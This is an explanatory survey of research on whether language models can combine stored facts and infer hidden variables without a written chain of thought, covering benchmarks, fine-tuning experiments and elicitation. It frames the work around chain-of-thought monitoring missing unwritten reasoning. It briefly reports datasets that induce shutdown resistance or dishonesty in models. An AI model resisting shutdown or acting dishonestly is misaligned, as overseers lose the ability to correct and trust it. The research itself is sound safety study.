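The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" contains no evidence about its answer, so a model must combine two stored facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this example to illustrate a common pattern. Models can answer such questions if they first write down the bridge entity, but often fail when they have to answer immediately.

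### Testing the single facts first

The basic test asks a model for two single facts, such as who performed *Imagine* and who John Lennon's spouse was, and then asks a question that combines them, such as who the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was. A model cannot combine facts it lacks, so the tester counts only the cases in which it gets both single facts right. The compositionality gap is the share of those cases in which it gets the combined question wrong. The term comes from Press and colleagues (2022), who, according to Balesni and colleagues, found a considerable gap in several models.

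Suppose a tester writes 100 two-hop questions. The model knows both facts for 60 of them and answers 36 of those 60 correctly. Then

gap = (60 − 36) / 60 = 40%.

Dividing the 24 failures by all 100 questions would give a failure rate of only 24%. By that measure, a model could look better at combining facts just because it knew fewer of them.

The other 40 questions can help estimate the floor. If the model gets four of them right despite missing at least one of the facts, it is right about 10% of the time without combining anything. Under the earlier formula, the share of derived answers among the 60 is then (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 56%. This estimate may be too low, because models often store facts they fail to produce when asked, and the model may have derived some of the four answers from such facts.

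The tester should ask the combined question twice, once letting the model write out a chain of thought and once requiring it to answer immediately. The first result shows whether the model can derive the answer from its stored facts at all, and the second shows whether it can do so without writing out its steps. The second matters to safety researchers because they hope to catch misbehavior by reading models' chains of thought, and they would miss any reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

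Recall is also harder to test if a model can combine facts without writing anything. Testers often turn thinking off to find out what a model remembers, as Calderon and colleagues did when they checked which facts models encode. Even then, the model may have derived a correct answer instead of recalling it.

### Removing shortcuts

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a poor test question, because texts about the song often mention Yoko Ono. A model could link the song directly to her without using the fact that John Lennon performed it. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that memorized answers explain most, though not all, of models' success when they answer real-world two-hop questions without a chain of thought.

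To remove such questions, a tester can search the training data for documents that mention both the starting point and the answer, and drop every question with a match. This also drops some good questions, since a document can mention both without stating how they are related. For a closed model, the tester has to search public web text instead and hope that it resembles the training data.

Other questions are too easy to guess. If a question asks for the country where someone's spouse was born, "the United States" will often be right, and if the person has an Italian name, that suggests Italy. The tester can remove either the person's name or the mention of the spouse, then drop any question the model still answers correctly.

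Some descriptions also work almost like names. Texts use "the 17th US president" so often for Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday takes only one real step. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, avoided such phrases and instead linked unrelated facts through numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Hardly any text would connect that element with Tesla's age at death. The answers also varied enough that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

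Even without shortcuts, a model's two-hop accuracy depends heavily on the kind of facts it has to combine. When Greenblatt limited the final step to facts that seemed especially well known, such as which element has a given atomic number, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because it recalls award winners unusually well and the narrower set left them out.

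### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorized answers by inventing the facts. They made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (Showing is a city). They then fine-tuned, or further trained, four existing models on these facts. The largest model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document.

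For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers held back the combined questions for the other 243 pairs as the test.

The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They generally did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't. Without written steps, the two open models assigned the correct city no higher probability than a city from another question.

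The researchers then tried to improve the accuracy of one of the open models, Llama 3 8B. A model processes text through a series of layers, so it can find Hay first and then look up her birthplace only if the birthplace is stored in a later layer than the marriage. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy would still be around 50% if order were the only problem. Neither training the model to store the facts in the right order nor training it to represent the bridge entity partway through processing changed its accuracy.

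The model got some answers right without written steps when both facts appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of combining, because a model can directly link Russ and Showing if a document mentions both, much like *Imagine* and Ono. The model also got some right when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts from ten other pairs. That is better evidence of reasoning without written steps, but the model no longer had to find the facts in its weights.

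### Why the first conclusion changed

The first version of the paper, from 2024, presented as its main result that models failed completely when the facts came from separate documents. This suggested that models can't combine separately learned facts without writing anything down, which would help people who rely on reading chains of thought. The 2025 revision is more cautious because another experiment gave a different result.

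Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that could be combined with real ones. For example, it learned that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. It could have learned from its original training data that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document connected him with Nadia. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered roughly 20% of the questions that required combining the two, clearly more than chance.

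Going by these averages, the model knew both facts in about 64% of cases and combined them in roughly 31% of those (20 / 64), which gives a compositionality gap of around 69%. This figure is rough because the averages cover different kinds of questions and some of the correct answers must be guesses.

The researchers conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from the original training. But the invented fact always came first in the chain and the real one second, so their experiment doesn't show whether models can combine the two when the real fact comes first.

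The order of the two facts probably matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on facts about made-up symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training. They did so even when the first fact had appeared only on its own, although learning took longer. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

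Zhang and colleagues examined the layers and found that the lower ones identified the bridge entity correctly, but the upper ones failed to look up the second fact from it. When a model trains on a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to pass it on, so the upper layers don't learn to do the second lookup. When the researchers ran the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use facts from any layer, the models succeeded on every kind of two-hop question in the test.

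This would explain the results for Scala and Showing. The original training data discusses Scala in many contexts, so Llama may have had practice using facts about it as a second step. It had no such practice with Hay's birthplace. If this is right, a model should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented. A tester could check this by teaching a model that Yoko Ono owns a fictional boat, then asking which boat John Lennon's wife owns.

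Tests that use invented facts may therefore underestimate how well a model can combine facts. If a model fails with newly taught facts, that is only weak evidence that it would fail with facts that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Some models struggle to use even one stored fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. The models could state nearly everyone's date of birth. The researchers then trained the models to answer simple questions about some of the people, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, and tested the models on the others. They also ranked 100 college majors by arbitrary "luckiness" and asked which of two people had the luckier major.

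| Question | People used for practice | Baseline | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The task was much easier when the models wrote the month, such as "October", before judging whether it was even-numbered. They needed thousands of examples to learn which months are even, although a dozen are enough in principle. Practice with the facts written out gave little or no help when the models later had to answer immediately.

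Allen-Zhu and Li call this a fundamental limitation of language models. But the table shows that models can learn the tasks involving months, though very slowly. Ranking majors was much harder, and accuracy stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples.

GPT-4 had similar problems. It knew 99% of a set of celebrities' birth dates. But when it had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen less text about the older group. But dates within one decade are also closer together, so a rough idea of when someone lived helps less.

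These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right total 85.7% of the time when adding two stored numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death.

### The reversal curse

A model can also store a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, the order used in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When facts were taught with the name first, the model never gave the right name from the description, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one.

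GPT-4 could easily reverse such a statement if it was in the prompt, so the failure is in what models learn from a sentence during training, not in whether they understand that "A is B" implies "B is A". Training didn't produce this very simple conclusion, although *Connecting the Dots* showed with its hidden city that training can sometimes produce conclusions that no document stated.

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers reversed the questions it had answered correctly, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though they gave it ten attempts at each question and counted any right answer as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

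A model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other, which can distort the compositionality gap. To answer "Where did Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son go to school?", a model has to get from the mother to her son, Tom Cruise. A tester who instead asks who Tom Cruise's mother is will count the fact as known if the model answers correctly, and then conclude that the model failed the combined question because it can't combine facts. The tester should ask about each fact in the direction that the combined question uses.

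Writing out intermediate steps sometimes lets a model derive an answer that it cannot recall directly. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, however, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text with that number.

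Developers can also change how they train a model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact in the backward version, and greatly improved their results on reversed questions. Outsiders usually don't know whether a developer has done something similar, so they can't assume that a closed model has stored a fact only in the order people normally write it.

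### How many steps newer models take without writing

In January 2023, AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Three years later, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

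Adding two numbers from memory is relatively easy, because a model can look up both at once. In a chain, it can't look up the next fact until it has found the previous one. Greenblatt's main test used chains of two to four steps. The table gives accuracy when models answered without writing out intermediate steps. "Filler" means that the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model more text to process before it answers.

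| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-step problems and 3.9% on three-step problems, even with whichever prompt worked best. The three-step score is no better than guessing. On four-step problems, every model scored at or near chance.

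To check that the questions were fair, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the single facts and got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt did not run this check on the older models, so GPT-4 may have failed some questions because it did not know the facts, rather than because it could not combine them.

Having to recall the facts adds to the difficulty of combining them. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than three quarters of the four-step ones, without writing out the steps. It had much more trouble when it had to recall each fact from its weights.

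Researchers also have a hard time being sure that a model answers without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer, limited the answer to 20 tokens, and marked it wrong if the response included any reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

### GPT-6 Astra

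OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, goes considerably further. Early results suggested that, without writing out steps, it could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on those problems, and wrote new questions to find out. The API reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

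One group of questions extends the same chain step by step. To answer the shortest question, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace the name Belgrade with a description, the last capital down the Danube, then replace the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and finally replace Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

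| Starting point | Attempts per model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20 | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably comes from the length of the chain rather than a missing fact. Even the 20% may reflect guessing rather than derivation, because most surnames have four to nine letters and a guess among the matching elements would be right about one time in six.

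A model might also skip the geography and guess the inventor, since few airports are named after one. But that shortcut would work equally well for all four versions, and Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew. Another question asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. Astra still scored 100% when that question's chain was made longer, so it may have followed the extra steps or never needed them.

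Subramani estimates that Astra can handle chains of about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a rough estimate from 24 questions. Asking each one at least 20 times shows how reliably Astra answers that question, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. Even so, the difference between the models is large, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

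The reason for the improvement is uncertain. The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes text through the same layers more than once, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layers of computation. Looping would give a model another chance to look up a fact after finding the bridge entity, and it repaired the small models of Zhang and colleagues. Raschka thinks the report about Astra is probably true, but credits most of the model's general improvement to better training and data.

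### What filler can and cannot add

Filler can help with more than stored facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many of thirteen recent models did better on arithmetic when the numbers from 1 to 100 were added to the prompt. GPT-5.5 went from 98.5% to 100% on multiplying four-digit numbers, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either of the two tasks. A plain prompt may therefore understate how much a model can derive without visible reasoning, so testers should also try filler and repeated questions.

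Filler can't fully replace written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves mathematically that a model answering in one pass is limited on serial tasks, in which each step depends on the result of the last. Filler doesn't raise this limit, because its content is fixed in advance and can't carry an intermediate result forward as a written step does. A fixed number of loops doesn't remove the limit either.

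The proof is compatible with the gains from filler tokens, because a model can improve while below its limit. The extra tokens probably let the model look up several facts in parallel or search for the same fact more thoroughly. The theorem also doesn't give the number of stored facts a particular model can chain together, so researchers still have to measure that for each new model.

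## Testing reconstruction of hidden variables from scattered data

A model can answer a two-step question only if its training data stated both facts somewhere. Researchers can also scatter the evidence so that no document comes close to stating the answer, and the model has to infer a hidden variable from thousands of small observations. *Connecting the Dots*, by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues, tested this with five kinds of hidden variable, including the identity of a city labelled only "City 50337". The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

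### Finding a city from its distances

Besides Paris (City 50337), the hidden cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers compared each of the five with 500 distant known cities, giving distances and compass directions in five wordings. With a few comparisons among the hidden cities, this made 5,045 documents per city. They also changed every distance by a random amount of up to 200 km, so that the model couldn't match the numbers to distances it had memorized.

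No single document settles the answer. One gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, and another gives the distance to Santiago as 11,800 km. Allowing for the random changes, London fits both figures as well as Paris does. The distance to Cairo is more useful, since Cairo is about 3,200 km from Paris and 3,500 km from London, but an error of 200 km either way could still hide the difference. Many distances together are enough. If the known cities lie in all directions and the errors are independent, the best possible estimate is off, north–south and east–west, by roughly

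σ × √(2 / *n*),

where σ is the typical error of one distance and *n* the number of distances. With σ at 115 km and *n* at 500, this is about 7 km.

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models were much less precise. Their predicted distances to faraway cities that were not in the training documents were off by 283 km on average. But few cities as famous as Paris are that close to it, and the models named the right city 56% of the time when the researchers asked which one a code stood for. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones from neighboring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

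GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning mostly refused to say what City 50337 was, so the researchers measured a baseline by counting how often a fine-tuned model gave each city's name when asked about any of the five codes. Averaged over the cities, this baseline can't exceed 20%, because a model that says "Paris" more often has to say the other names less often. A habit of naming famous cities therefore can't explain the 56%.

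The multiple-choice questions had a less obvious flaw. If the wrong options are the countries closest to France, France is geographically in the middle, and even a model without the fine-tuning tends to choose it. The researchers avoided this by using the countries closest to Belgium as the options, which include France but don't surround it.

### Coins, functions and parity

The other four tasks hide different kinds of quantity. The results are for GPT-3.5.

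| Hidden quantity | Content of one document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | One flip | Low accuracy, but the probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin for 22 of 24 models |
| A function, such as *x* + 14 | One input and its output | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
| A pair of functions, without names | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Low accuracy, but above the baseline |
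| Variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | 80% probability on the correct value, where chance is 50% |

The coin task shows how many documents a model can combine. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, and be right in 90% of cases, someone needs *n* flips, where

√*n* ≈ 1.28 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7) ≈ 11.

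That is about 121 flips, and the paper's own calculation gives 122. Each document contained only one flip, so the models must have drawn on more than a hundred documents. Their answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, a difference that a tester who recorded only the answers would have missed.

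In the function task, memorizing would have been enough to do well on the training questions, because each of the 19 functions had only 198 possible inputs and each input-output pair appeared about 13 times in training. Writing a function's definition is a better test, because no document contained one. The models could also work backward from an output to the input, although they had been trained only in the other direction. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the models had learned a simple rule and could already invert rules of that kind.

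In the parity task, the parity of a single sum of three variables gives no information about any one of them. If *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ is odd, *X*₁ is 1 in half of the possible cases. But if another document shows that *X*₂ + *X*₃ is even, *X*₁ has to be 1.

### Why storage can't explain the answers

In most tests of inference, the tester has to argue that the model never read the answer. Here, the researchers wrote the documents and chose the codes at random, so the model could not have read that City 50337 was Paris, either before or during fine-tuning. They repeated the city experiment ten times with new codes, which makes it very unlikely that a code happened to suggest its city.

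The design doesn't by itself show whether the model reached its conclusion during training or recalled the documents when asked and worked out the answer then. To find out, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without a chain of thought. The model did worse on every task, and failed almost completely with the cities, coins and parities. Lack of evidence can't explain the failure with the coins, since 200 flips are more than enough. A model that can't draw the conclusion from documents in its prompt is unlikely to draw it from memories of them, so it probably did most of the inference during training. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, suggests that this happens because the model learns to compress the data, and storing "City 50337 is Paris" takes up less room than storing hundreds of distances.

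This comparison doesn't show that training is generally a better way to supply evidence. The researchers did not try to get the best results from prompting, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the city documents in its prompt, though still worse than fine-tuned models. A current model allowed to reason in writing would probably find the city easily from a list of distances.

### Failures, and the objection about fine-tuning

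The researchers chose famous cities because less famous ones didn't work. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The evidence was precise enough to make both distinctions, so the model's existing preference for famous cities must have outweighed it. The 56% therefore comes from easy cases. The models also struggled with functions that both multiply and add, although they managed additions as unusual as *x* + 883.

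Every document about the cities also began with an instruction identifying the codes as stand-ins for real cities. This revealed what kind of answer was needed, which ordinary text would not do. The task with unnamed pairs of functions removes this help, and accuracy on it was poor.

The main objection is that fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one question is very different from ordinary training, in which the relevant documents are scattered among billions of others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection, because it suggests that narrow training makes unusually conspicuous changes to a model. Treutlein and colleagues accept that ordinary training could make the task harder, but reply that its greater variety could also help. In 2024, they thought models were unlikely to draw such conclusions in situations that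 matter for safety, which would require much more complicated reasoning.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training questions, so it was apparently better at drawing the conclusion. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What the model learns during fine-tuning

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the effects of similar fine-tuning on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a small add-on to one layer and recorded what it added to the activations. Apart from its overall size and sign, the addition was nearly the same for every text, including a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

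Researchers call such a fixed addition a steering vector because it pushes the model toward a concept or behavior. When Wang and colleagues extracted the vector and used it without the add-on, the model still showed some of the same generalization, though less reliably. They could also train a steering vector directly. For the cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared in the text.

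In one task, they trained the model to choose the safer of two options, then asked whether it was cautious or inclined to take risks. The words most closely associated with the resulting vector included "cautious", "lowering", Chinese and Japanese words for reduction, and "clarinet". The vectors for the cities and functions had no such readable meaning. These vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for "London" and those for its code. Retraining from a different random start produced a different vector.

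Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a concept of London, linked to everything it knows about the city, and that fine-tuning only finds a way to activate it. This would explain how a model trained only on distances can answer questions about food. It also fits the failure with Ankara, if the concept of Istanbul is easier to activate. If so, the model selects its answer from concepts it already has, and success with famous cities is little evidence that training could produce a conclusion it has no concept for. The function *x* + 883 is a partial counterexample, but the model may have concepts of addition and of 883 that it can combine.

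The result also depends on how the tester fine-tunes the model. When Wang and colleagues trained add-ons to all of Gemma's layers instead of one, the model learned almost nothing about what the hidden cities and functions were. A tester who tried only that method could have concluded that Gemma could not make these inferences.

### Broad conclusions from narrow data

The hidden variable can also be a fact about whoever wrote the training data, or about the model itself. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model trained on insecure code may report that the code it writes is insecure. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. It then expressed left-wing or right-wing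 views on subjects far from economics. Training on answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes another case, in which the hidden variable is a source's reliability. Models trained on data that agreed with some sources and contradicted others later learned more from the reliable ones.

Not all of these effects are inferences. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several effects that earlier researchers found. Training on outdated bird names makes a model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, which is reasonable because old names are evidence of an old text. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in general, although insecure code is much weaker evidence of bad character. Training on number sequences generated by a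 model with a preference for a certain animal can give another model the same preference, although the numbers are no evidence for it. A test of derivation should count only effects that the data support.

Ye and colleagues built a system that automatically searches for such datasets. Each one has about 150 prompts and responses, looks like ordinary training data, and changes a model's behavior in a way that a reader would not expect. They found 6,575, covering eight behaviors, such as resisting being shut down. In a test on 64 datasets, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%. A dataset qualified if it made the behavior more common than in the original model by a statistically detectable amount, so some effects may be small.

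These experiments also weaken the objection that models draw broad conclusions only in artificial research settings. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching it business skills had made it more dishonest. The dataset was part of a commercial model's training, although the model picked up an unwanted habit rather than discovering a hidden fact.

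Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five models that the same mechanism produces both correct generalizations from new facts and some hallucinations. The model links concepts that appear together, whether or not one causes the other. For example, after learning about several invented people who live in France, speak French and play chess, a model may reasonably infer that another person living in France speaks French, but also infer without good reason that this person plays chess. A tester should therefore include some unrelated attributes and count how often the model wrongly infers them.

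### Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game

A model can also infer hidden rules during the test, from evidence it has to collect. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must discover what these actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little.

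*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes several precautions the foundation took against recall and lucky guesses. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. The easy opening levels were an exception in practice, since random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts.

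The precautions were a response to problems with the two earlier versions, which asked models to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt never mentioned these colors. The model had evidently trained on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many of these puzzles that the models had little left to infer.

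The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, *h* / *a*)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Scoring by number of actions penalizes blind trial and error, which suits a test of inference because a player who has worked out the rules needs fewer moves. Later levels count for more. In the paper's example with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the game's score.

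The formula also makes low scores hard to interpret. In March 2026 the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, just within that limit, would score 0.2² / 15, or 0.27%. The models may therefore have completed many of the opening levels and understood some rules that they failed to use.

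Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The foundation says people can solve all the games, but nobody has shown that a typical person could solve them all.

### How the scores rose from under 1% to 100%

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported results from a harness that instead kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

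GPT-6 Astra made a much larger advance in September. The table shows the scores that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for the semi-private games, with the standard harness and with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses its history.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
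| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the setting without reasoning, where there should have been no earlier reasoning to keep, so the adapter's main advantage was probably access to the history of the game. With the standard harness, a model that leaves an observation out of its notes loses that evidence, so a low score may reflect poor notes rather than an inability to infer the rules.

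In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapter to do so.

These scores are strong evidence that the models infer rules. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can't have been winning by trying everything. Its notes recorded objects, controls and plans in its own compact code. When Astra could write and run programs in a separate experiment, ARC Prize found that it built a working model of each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, fight, and predict where the patrols would go, and checked the predictions against what happened.

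OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, which would have given it practice at discovering such rules. Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each private game, so its answers would count as derived, but they would be weaker evidence that it could discover completely different kinds of rules. Such preparation can be narrow. In the benchmark's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, and its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

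Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a player has to perceive the grid, explore, guess the goal and plan as well as infer the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of games with hidden rules, argues that part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty is perceptual and that its concepts are fairly simple. The foundation replies that perception can't be what limits models, since they can solve some games from the same input once they have the right strategy. That is convincing for those games but not necessarily for the others. To measure only inference, a tester could show the model a recording of someone else's play and ask it to predict the result of a new action, which would require no exploring or planning.

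## Drawing out the model's full ability during a test

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the harness, even with the same model. A tester who had seen only the lower scores would have underestimated how well it can infer rules. Every test of inference has this problem, because each test shows only what a model did with one prompt, one level of reasoning effort and one set of tools.

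A model that fails to derive an answer under one set of test conditions might still derive it under others. The share of answers it derives is therefore a lower bound on its ability, as long as the tester has excluded recalled answers and guesses and has asked enough questions to rule out luck. Testers can raise that bound through elicitation, which means changing the prompt, effort, tools or even the model's training to bring out more of what it can do.

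How much elicitation matters depends on the task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites a 2024 finding by the research organization METR that differences in elicitation had a much larger effect on some agent tasks than differences between model versions. METR also estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR treats these estimates as lower bounds and spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harnesses for two of the models it tested. But the same paper also describes a study by Gringras of six leading models, in which the harness had little effect on safety scores once the questions had the same format.

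### Why weak elicitation hurts derived answers most

Suppose a question takes *n* steps and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. The table shows what happens if a better prompt raises *p* from 90% to 97%.

| Steps | 90% per step | 97% per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
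| 2 | 81% | 94% | 13 points |
| 4 | 66% | 89% | 23 points |
| 8 | 43% | 78% | 35 points |

The weaker prompt lowers the score by 7 points on questions that take one step, recalling a stored fact, and by 23 points on questions that take four steps. A tester who used only the weaker prompt could conclude that the model can recall facts but can't combine them, when it is actually making a few more mistakes at every step.

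A weak prompt can lower accuracy by fewer percentage points on multi-step questions than on simple recall, even when the proportional loss is larger. Suppose a better prompt raises the model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 60%. Accuracy on one-step recall questions rises by 10 points, while accuracy on questions that require four correct steps rises by only 7, from 6% to 13%. However, the model now gets about twice as many four-step questions right, compared with a fifth more one-step questions.

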